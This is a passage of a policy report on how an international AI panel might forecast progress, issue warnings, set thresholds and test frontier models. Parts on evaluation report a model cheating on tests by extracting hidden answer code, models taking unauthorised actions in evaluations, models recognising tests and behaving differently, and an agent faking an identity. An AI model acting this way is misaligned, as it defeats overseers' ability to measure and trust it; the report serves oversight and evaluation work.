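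In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) then showed how much other reasonable choices could change the results. Claude Opus 4.6, which it had added in February, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones, which are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. By February, the 88.6-day trend gave roughly 10 hours and the 196.5-day trend roughly 7. One defensible choice about which tasks to count therefore decides which trend the model seems to follow. (Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the gap was mostly noise from a small number of them.)

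The measurements then reached their limit. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the lowest forecast in the table is above 16 hours, so this set of tasks could not have shown which of the three forecasts was right.

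Longer tasks alone would not solve the problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that calls for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

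Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These tasks are far shorter than 93 hours, or even 19. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about how much AI can do at work and how fast that is growing.

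He is right about the level, but the growth is harder to dismiss. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. At that success rate, task length at least doubled in seven months, which is about as fast as METR's slowest trend. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October in the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. A panel that used METR's figures would have to specify the kind of work and the success rate its forecast covered.

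### The record of expert forecasts

The Brier score measures the error in a forecast of a yes-or-no event. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, so they scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The experts in the tournament gave 8.6% and scored about 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

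The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets the best score on average by saying 30%. But a single score is weak evidence of skill, since even a well-judged forecast of 2.3% will score badly about once in 43 times.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews that tournament's 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated how much cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity would become. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate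 than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the formula either.

The institute's later surveys of AI experts had similar trouble. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, according to a note beneath the institute's post, so a few more correct solutions raise the score sharply. Earlier models had solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

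The spring 2026 survey asked about METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's score was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

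Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected very fast progress. Their median forecast for AI's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They did worse on real-world effects, expecting three leading companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cyberattacks, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three happened, so their average Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but they are closer to a safety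 panel's concerns than a mathematics test is.

Opinions differ most about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's spring survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Epoch AI asked its respondents about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is if anything a higher bar, yet half of them expected such machines by 2030.

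The gap has since grown, because several well-known forecasters moved their dates closer in November 2026, after METR published a study of Anthropic's research. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Forecasters' past accuracy cannot yet settle this dispute, because the people who did best on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had views of the long-run risks similar to everyone else's.

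### Early warning

An early warning is a forecast or measurement that somebody has agreed to act on. The designers of a warning system have to decide what to watch, whom to tell and how soon, and how many false alarms to tolerate.

Many researchers would track how much AI speeds up AI research, since this could speed up every other trend. The study that moved the forecasters' dates is the most thorough attempt to measure this so far. METR's team worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It gave almost no weight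 to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. An international panel would probably have to accept the same terms. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of this kind. Such a law would help a panel more than invitations do, because a company can stop inviting people just when its figures become alarming.

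A panel would want indicators besides this one, such as the longest tasks that models complete, their success at breaking into computer systems, and incident reports from developers. It should also track how often models cheat in tests, because evaluators' other figures become less reliable as cheating increases. And it would have to notice gaps in the data. METR cautions against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its list has omitted several recent ones.

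A panel could not produce a reviewed report fast enough to give early warning. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The Anthropic study took eleven weeks and appeared a week later, and the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out about two months afterwards. With a doubling time of 89 days, task length grows by more than 80% in eleven weeks. The panel would therefore need a shorter procedure for alerts, with a few members authorised to send them.

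The first alert should probably go to the developer and its country's safety institute, within days, because they can retest the model and restrict access to it. Other governments would hear next, and the public would get a version without details that might help an attacker. This order has a political drawback, since most UN members have no safety institute and would learn of a danger after the countries whose companies had created it.

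How many false alarms the panel should accept depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that a false alarm does harm F, that a missed danger does harm M, and that a warning would prevent M. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the panel should warn when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing the danger would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the panel should warn whenever p is above 10%.

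A panel that follows this rule will often raise false alarms, and governments should know that in advance. Suppose a dangerous jump in ability occurs in one calendar quarter in 50, and the panel's indicator detects 90% of such jumps but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. Only about one alarm in six would be genuine. After four or five false alarms, many ministers would stop reading the alerts, and companies that had delayed a harmless model would demand an explanation.

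Missed warnings are harder to notice but, judging by past forecasts, may be more likely. Both groups in the 2022 tournament gave the Olympiad medal a probability below 10%. If the question had concerned a dangerous ability, a panel that relied on either group's forecast and issued warnings only at 10% or above would not have warned anyone.

The panel can reduce both errors by first sending an alert that only asks a safety institute to repeat a test. Such an alert does little harm if it is wrong, so F is small and the panel can send it at a probability of 1% or 2%. It can then keep its public warnings for cases that the test confirms. Any heavier duties later, such as delaying a release, depend on thresholds that governments and developers have agreed on beforehand.

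### Probabilities, ranges and disagreements

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at about its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. It does not say how likely each of these is. More than 100 experts could accept that statement, and it warns governments against planning for a single future. But almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove it wrong, and a minister could not use it in the rule above, which needs a value for p.

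Probabilities would be more useful. Each of the forty members can give a number privately, and the panel can publish the median and the spread. The 2022 tournament suggests that the median will be more accurate than most members' own forecasts. If the members had to negotiate a single number instead, the most patient would have too much influence.

A median forecast can also hide whether experts are each unsure or disagree with one another, which a government needs to know to choose its response. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run the institute's expert surveys, found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. If every expert is unsure, a government can only prepare for several outcomes. But if two camps are each fairly confident, it can identify what evidence would show which is right and pay someone to collect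 it.

Much of the disagreement about AI progress seems to be over whether gains on tasks that a computer can mark will carry over to work that needs judgement. A panel could state this disagreement and name the results that would support one side or the other, such as future scores on METR's open-ended tasks.

The best format for a forecast therefore depends on how soon it can be checked. For questions that resolve within a year or two, a panel should publish probabilities, score them afterwards, and include a simple trend extrapolation so that readers can see whether the experts do better. For AGI or a catastrophe, nobody can check the numbers in time and the record gives little reason to trust one camp over another, so explaining the disagreements is more useful than reporting a median. If the panel does publish a median, it should also publish the spread, because readers may take "2050"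 as a predicted date and miss that a quarter of the probability falls before 2039, which is a reason to prepare.

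## Setting standards and capability thresholds

Governments or developers have to agree in advance on the duties that follow a warning, because a company with a finished model to sell will dispute any new limit. They can write these duties and the test that triggers them into a standard.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an analysis from Oxford, finds that existing international standards for managing AI risks are often abstract, were not written with frontier models in mind, and change too slowly. Companies have therefore written their own rules. At least 12 had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). With separate rules, two companies can measure the same danger differently and have different obligations to the public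 when they find it.

### From a finding to a duty

Suppose researchers find that AI models are getting better at breaking into computer networks. Turning this finding into a duty takes six steps:

1. **Define the harm.** "Cyberattacks" is too broad. The rule might concern people with little training who use a model to shut down a hospital's network.
2. **Choose an indicator.** Nobody can measure the harm before it happens, so the rule needs something measurable that rises with it, such as how often a model takes over a mock hospital network without human help.
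3. **Fix the test method.** The standard has to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools, and whether the company's filters are on. Otherwise two laboratories will get different scores for one model.
4. **Set the level.** The threshold might be success in 20% of attempts.
5. **Attach a response.** The developer might have to inform a safety institute, protect the model against theft, or delay its release.
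6. **Revise.** The rule should say who may change the test or the level, and on what evidence.

The threshold and the testing method depend on each other. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run is above the 20% threshold, but if testers make only ten attempts, it has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once and passing as safe. With 50 attempts, its chance of scoring below 20% is about 4%. Rule-makers can require more attempts or leave a margin by lowering the threshold, though a wide margin will also flag some harmless models.

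### Compute thresholds and the EU AI Act

The best-known legal threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, not on a test of its capabilities. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

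A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, which is the great advantage of this kind of threshold. For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

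DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The EU's presumption therefore covered Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests it ran.

Such cases should become more common as training becomes more efficient. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited research showing that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall probably comes from cheaper chips, which do not reduce the number of operations. But if better methods reduce the operations needed fivefold every two years, developers could match a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 with 2 × 10^24 in 2026 and 4 × 10^23 in 2028. Cheaper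 chips also let more developers cross the threshold with models that have become ordinary.

Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors. Lowering it would catch the efficient models along with many harmless ones, and raising it would exclude more of both. The Act partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to amend the threshold, exempt a model above it whose developer shows that it poses no systemic risk, or designate a model below it, including after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The threshold is therefore a first filter, and its accuracy depends on how actively the Commission uses these powers.

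### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much its training cost. A shared test would have ranked DeepSeek's and Meta's models by their results. But results come only after some or all of the training, when the developer has already spent the money and someone could already steal the model.

More efficient training also causes errors with capability thresholds. A threshold can only catch models that somebody tests, and cheaper training adds developers whom no institute is watching. A model can also cross the threshold after passing the test, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. A fixed threshold can become too strict as well, because delaying a model's release protects hardly anyone if people can already download another with the same ability.

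Training compute should determine which models are tested, and the test results which duties apply. Other evidence, such as strong results on public benchmarks, should also be grounds for testing, so that capable models trained with less compute are not missed.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a third indicator. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended comparing developers' models by how well they predict text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

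L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is e^L. Better predictions mean a lower value of both.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the figures OpenAI published. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and 0.8 to 45%. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be, and said that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

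Under his proposal, developers would agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea.

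Perplexity corrects the main fault of a compute threshold because it reflects improvements from better methods as well as from more computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computation alone for this reason. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop before they reach the threshold.

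Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

- Companies test on different text, so their scores are not comparable.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity.
- No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, small changes in the score may accompany large jumps in ability.

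A standards body could solve the first problem by keeping a collection of text secret and measuring each model's loss on it per character, since companies also divide text into tokens differently. The third problem is more serious for safety, because a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model far more dangerous. The proposal is also incomplete, because Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

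| Indicator | When developers know it | Effect of more efficient training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Before training | Capable models fall below the line | Better methods |
| Capability test | Late in training or afterwards | More developers have models that need testing | Abilities that testers do not look for or fail to draw out |
| Perplexity | During training | The score improves too, so the line still works | Gains from reasoning and tools |

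### Food standards and the Codex

Governments have long adopted technical limits that experts proposed. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), whose members serve as individuals, has assessed chemicals in food since 1956. For an additive, it typically finds the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divides it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Rats tolerated 4,000 milligrams of the sweetener aspartame per kilogram of body weight a day, so JECFA set the acceptable daily intake for people at 40 milligrams per kilogram.

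JECFA's findings go to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, where more than 180 governments decide how much of a substance each food may contain. These standards are voluntary, but under a World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in 1995, a country whose food rules conform to them is presumed to comply with the agreement. A country that wants stricter rules has to justify them scientifically. The EU failed to do so for its ban on hormone-treated beef, and in 1999 the United States and Canada retaliated with tariffs.

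Once Codex standards mattered for trade, governments fought over them. JECFA had established a safe level for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, but the EU and China opposed a Codex standard for it. In 2012, the Codex Commission adopted one by 69 votes to 67. Governments on the losing side had little reason to treat such a close vote as settled science, and an AI standard with similar legal weight would probably lead to similar votes.

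### The Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, binds its members more directly. Any member government can nominate a chemical. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts then checks it against the treaty's criteria. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if more than half of it remains in water after two months or in soil after six. If the chemical meets the criteria, the committee assesses its risks, then the costs and likely effects of controlling it, and recommends whether to list it. Member governments decide. A listing can require them to eliminate the chemical or restrict its use, though they can opt out.

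Three features of the chemicals treaty would suit AI well. Its drafters set the criteria for adding chemicals before anyone knew which ones would come up, so later disputes are mostly about evidence. Governments can add a chemical without renegotiating the treaty, and the treaty says a lack of full scientific certainty should not stop a nomination.

The committee would be too slow for AI. Sweden nominated PFOS, a chemical used in stain-resistant coatings, in 2005, and governments listed it in 2009. Listing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, took from 2006 to 2017. Unlike a chemical, an AI model may gain abilities during the review as users find new ways to work with it, and its developer may have replaced it twice before governments vote.

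### Benchmarks and red lines

Among the proposals for AI, Suleyman and colleagues' IPAIS would do the least. Of the six steps, it would choose indicators and help develop test methods, but others would have to set the level and specify the response to reaching it. JECFA and the Codex divide their work in much the same way, except that JECFA also calculates a safe intake.

Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025, before she became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. The call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its signatories want these red lines to be "clear and verifiable", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and to build on the commitments companies have already made.

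Even a red line, which is a prohibition, needs a threshold before inspectors can apply it. Suppose governments ban AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers without permission. Inspectors would need a written threshold to decide whether a model breaks the rule if it does this once in a thousand attempts on a poorly protected test network. The call leaves governments to set such thresholds.

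They are unlikely to finish it in time. Neither the United States nor China has joined the voluntary Paris call. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. That is almost a year after the deadline. The leaders of some twenty countries have also asked for states to be convened when a model crosses agreed thresholds, which would require the thresholds to exist already. The ten principles published at the king's meeting with AI companies say that humans must always be in control of AI. Almost everyone shares that goal, but nobody can test a model against it until it has an indicator and a level.

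### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may move faster. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

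Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the watchdog's planned tasks. The watchdog would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, and decide who is qualified to audit them. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself.

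李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays that the authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to entry, because competitors would have to meet requirements they had no part in writing.

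As Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies took the idea from FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA's power comes from the federal government. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled inside the Trump administration. Nobody has said how the new authority would punish a member that broke its rules, or what would stop that member from leaving.

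By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch, but some of the authority's work had begun elsewhere. The three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have signed an AI accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signers agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has set up the body that is supposed to decide who is qualified.

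### Tests that saturate

Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI would advance too quickly for an international body's standards to keep up, and the history of public benchmarks supports their warning. If a committee had started in 2023 and taken three years to agree on the doctoral-level science test that the UN panel cited, it would have adopted the test just as the test stopped distinguishing the leading models.

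Saturation is less damaging to a threshold than to a ranking. If a duty begins at a score of 50%, testers need to know only whether a model is above or below that level. Once every frontier model scores 95%, the test still correctly shows that the duty applies to all of them. Saturation becomes a problem when rule-makers want a higher threshold with stricter duties and have no test hard enough to show which models have crossed it.

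Governments can prepare for tests becoming too easy by defining the harm and the required response in the treaty or law, and leaving the test methods in an annex that experts may update every few months. They can also write harder tests before they need them, and require the stricter duty by default if a model's ability exceeds what a test can measure. Companies would then have a reason to help build better tests. Memorised answers and models that recognise a test are harder to deal with, since they can make a score misleading even when the test is difficult enough.

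### Standards written by the regulated companies

AI companies know the most about their models, and they can write a test in weeks. They also have an interest in thresholds that their next product will not cross and standards that their smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. Ferguson warned that people could see such a request as "moat digging".

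One reply is to let companies contribute evidence but have a public body make the decision. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that a regulator set the standards, using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and that the standards never be lowered. This rule would stop companies from lobbying to get a threshold weakened, but it would also stop the regulator from correcting one that was too strict. It is also hard to apply when a new test replaces an old one, because a 20% score on one may be as worrying as 60% on the other. The regulator would need to run both tests on the same models for a while to find equivalent scores.

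The network of AI safety institutes is another candidate for setting standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that several organisations write standards in parallel, with the institutes playing a central role in keeping those standards consistent. The proposal assumes that the institutes are strong and independent. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Its allocation of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

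Companies will therefore probably write the first drafts of the standards. An international panel could review these drafts, publish its objections, and rerun the calculations behind each threshold. This requires far fewer staff than writing the standards, and it would give governments an independent opinion before they turned an industry rule into law.

### Value judgements in a technical level

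JECFA's safety factor of 100 is partly a decision about how cautious to be. JECFA sets the daily limit for aspartame at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while the US Food and Drug Administration sets it at 50. Both agencies consider the sweetener safe, and no experiment could show which limit is correct.

AI thresholds involve similar choices about acceptable risk, with higher stakes. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to cause a biological disaster, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so that the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If a model raises each person's chance to one in 100,000, the yearly risk becomes about 1%. Scientists can try to estimate these numbers, though at present they would be guessing at most of them. The people who would bear the risk should decide whether a tenfold increase is acceptable in return for faster medical research. If experts decide this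 for them by setting a threshold at a particular test score, few outsiders will notice that a choice was made.

Most ministers cannot tell what a test score of 20% implies, so governments would be better placed to choose a threshold if experts first described several options. For each option, the experts would estimate the remaining risk, how many current models would cross the threshold and how many of those would probably be harmless. Governments would then pick one and give their reasons. The experts would still influence the result through their choice of harms and tests, so they should also publish the indicators they rejected.

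## Testing models and recording incidents

A threshold has no effect until somebody tests a model against it. A panel that tests models, or pays others to do it, produces new evidence instead of only reviewing existing evidence. Testing also creates new problems, because the panel has to get access to the model, keep the model and the test questions secure, and respond if a company disputes the score.

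### One model's evaluation

Suppose a company plans to release a model in eight weeks, and a government institute wants to know whether the model can help an attacker break into a hospital's network.

The company and the institute first agree on dates, on who may see the model, and on what the institute may publish. The company usually has more bargaining power because it can walk away. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed minimum terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, a company may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. The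 evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses what access it had.

The company then supplies a version of the model, probably an unfinished one, since release is still eight weeks away. If training continues, customers may get a more capable model than the institute tested, so the agreement should allow a second, shorter test of the final version. The institute also asks for a copy without filters or trained refusals, because an attacker may find a way around them and because testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

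The company doesn't want anyone to copy its model, and the institute doesn't want its test questions to end up in the next model's training data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes one arrangement for protecting both, which the American standards agency NIST started in July 2026. Developers submit their models to a closed environment, where the agency tests them on data that the developers never see. For hacking tests, the facility must also contain the model, so the institute builds its mock hospital network on machines with no outside connection.

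The institute runs each task many times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which several countries' institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 computer-security tasks. One model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, and the other on 49%. An average success rate therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

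A poor score may mean that the model cannot do a task, or that the testers haven't found out how to get the model to do it. So testers rewrite the instructions, add tools and allow more time to see whether the score rises. On a harder set of tasks in the same exercise, one model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failures. Doubling the allowance barely improved its results, so the testers could conclude that the limit had not been hiding an ability. If the company permits it, testers can use a stronger method and train the model further on similar tasks.

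The institute sends its draft to the company, which may find mistakes, such as a broken tool that made the model fail. The company may also ask for deletions, and it can be hard to tell whether these protect the public or the company's reputation. Readers should at least learn that the company removed something and how much it mattered, as METR told them in its study of Anthropic. If the institute and the company disagree about a result, the institute can print the company's reply next to its own finding.

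The institute would not publish everything, even if the company had no objections. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Canada's safety institute recommends stating an evaluation's purpose and method clearly while withholding dangerous details, such as biological or cyber test data and ways of getting round a model's safeguards. In the hospital case, the institute might publish the success rate and the number of attempts but share the full logs only with the company and other governments' institutes.

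### What each level of access allows

The same institute could reach quite different conclusions about this model depending on what the company let it use.

| Access | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary user can get it to do | What it could do for someone who got round the filters |
| The model before release, without filters | What it can do when it doesn't refuse | Whether the testers drew out all of its ability |
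| Its written reasoning and full logs | How it reached a result, including by cheating | Whether the written reasoning is the real cause of the behaviour |
| Permission to train it further | A firmer upper estimate of its ability | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Its internal workings | Possible signs that it recognises a test or conceals knowledge | How far to trust these signs, since the methods are young |
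| The company's records and staff | Whether safeguards and internal use match the company's claims | Whatever the company did not show |

The rows are partly independent of one another. An evaluator inside the company may read every safety policy without ever running the model.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add that evaluators need lasting access. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that all ran on temporary resources, such as grants and free credits from companies. None of the five that compared models' abilities documented access to proprietary models before release, so their evidence came after the companies had decided to release the models. An evaluator who will need more credits from a company also has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

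### What a test can establish

A test is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. In August 2026, AISI announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations. According to the Greek news site Reporter, the models attacked websites and tried to insert malicious code. One such case shows that these models don't always stay within their instructions. It doesn't show how often customers would see the same thing, because customers have different tasks and tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test setting.

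A clean result is weaker evidence. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it behaves well in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs, an evaluator can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a product that handles a million tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, on test tasks that resemble what users ask for. The body that approves a release should decide how much evidence is enough.

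### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will measure a failure rate of 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, and running more tests will make her more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, an agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number. It then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. An agent that treats a task as a simulation may do things that it would refuse to do for an actual user. Among 156 tasks in English, the testers noticed at least two cases of this awareness in one agent and five in the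 other, but they could count only the cases in which an agent revealed it.

More realistic tests help, up to a point. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff of the Korean and Singaporean safety institutes connected agents to widely used tools, disguised the addresses of local machines, filled the files with irrelevant material, and let agents post messages in a real workspace on the messaging service Slack. The agents still showed signs of recognising a simulation. Evaluators can also compare how a model behaves in obvious and realistic tests, or look for recognition in its internal workings, which again requires more access than most of them have.

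### The international network and its joint exercises

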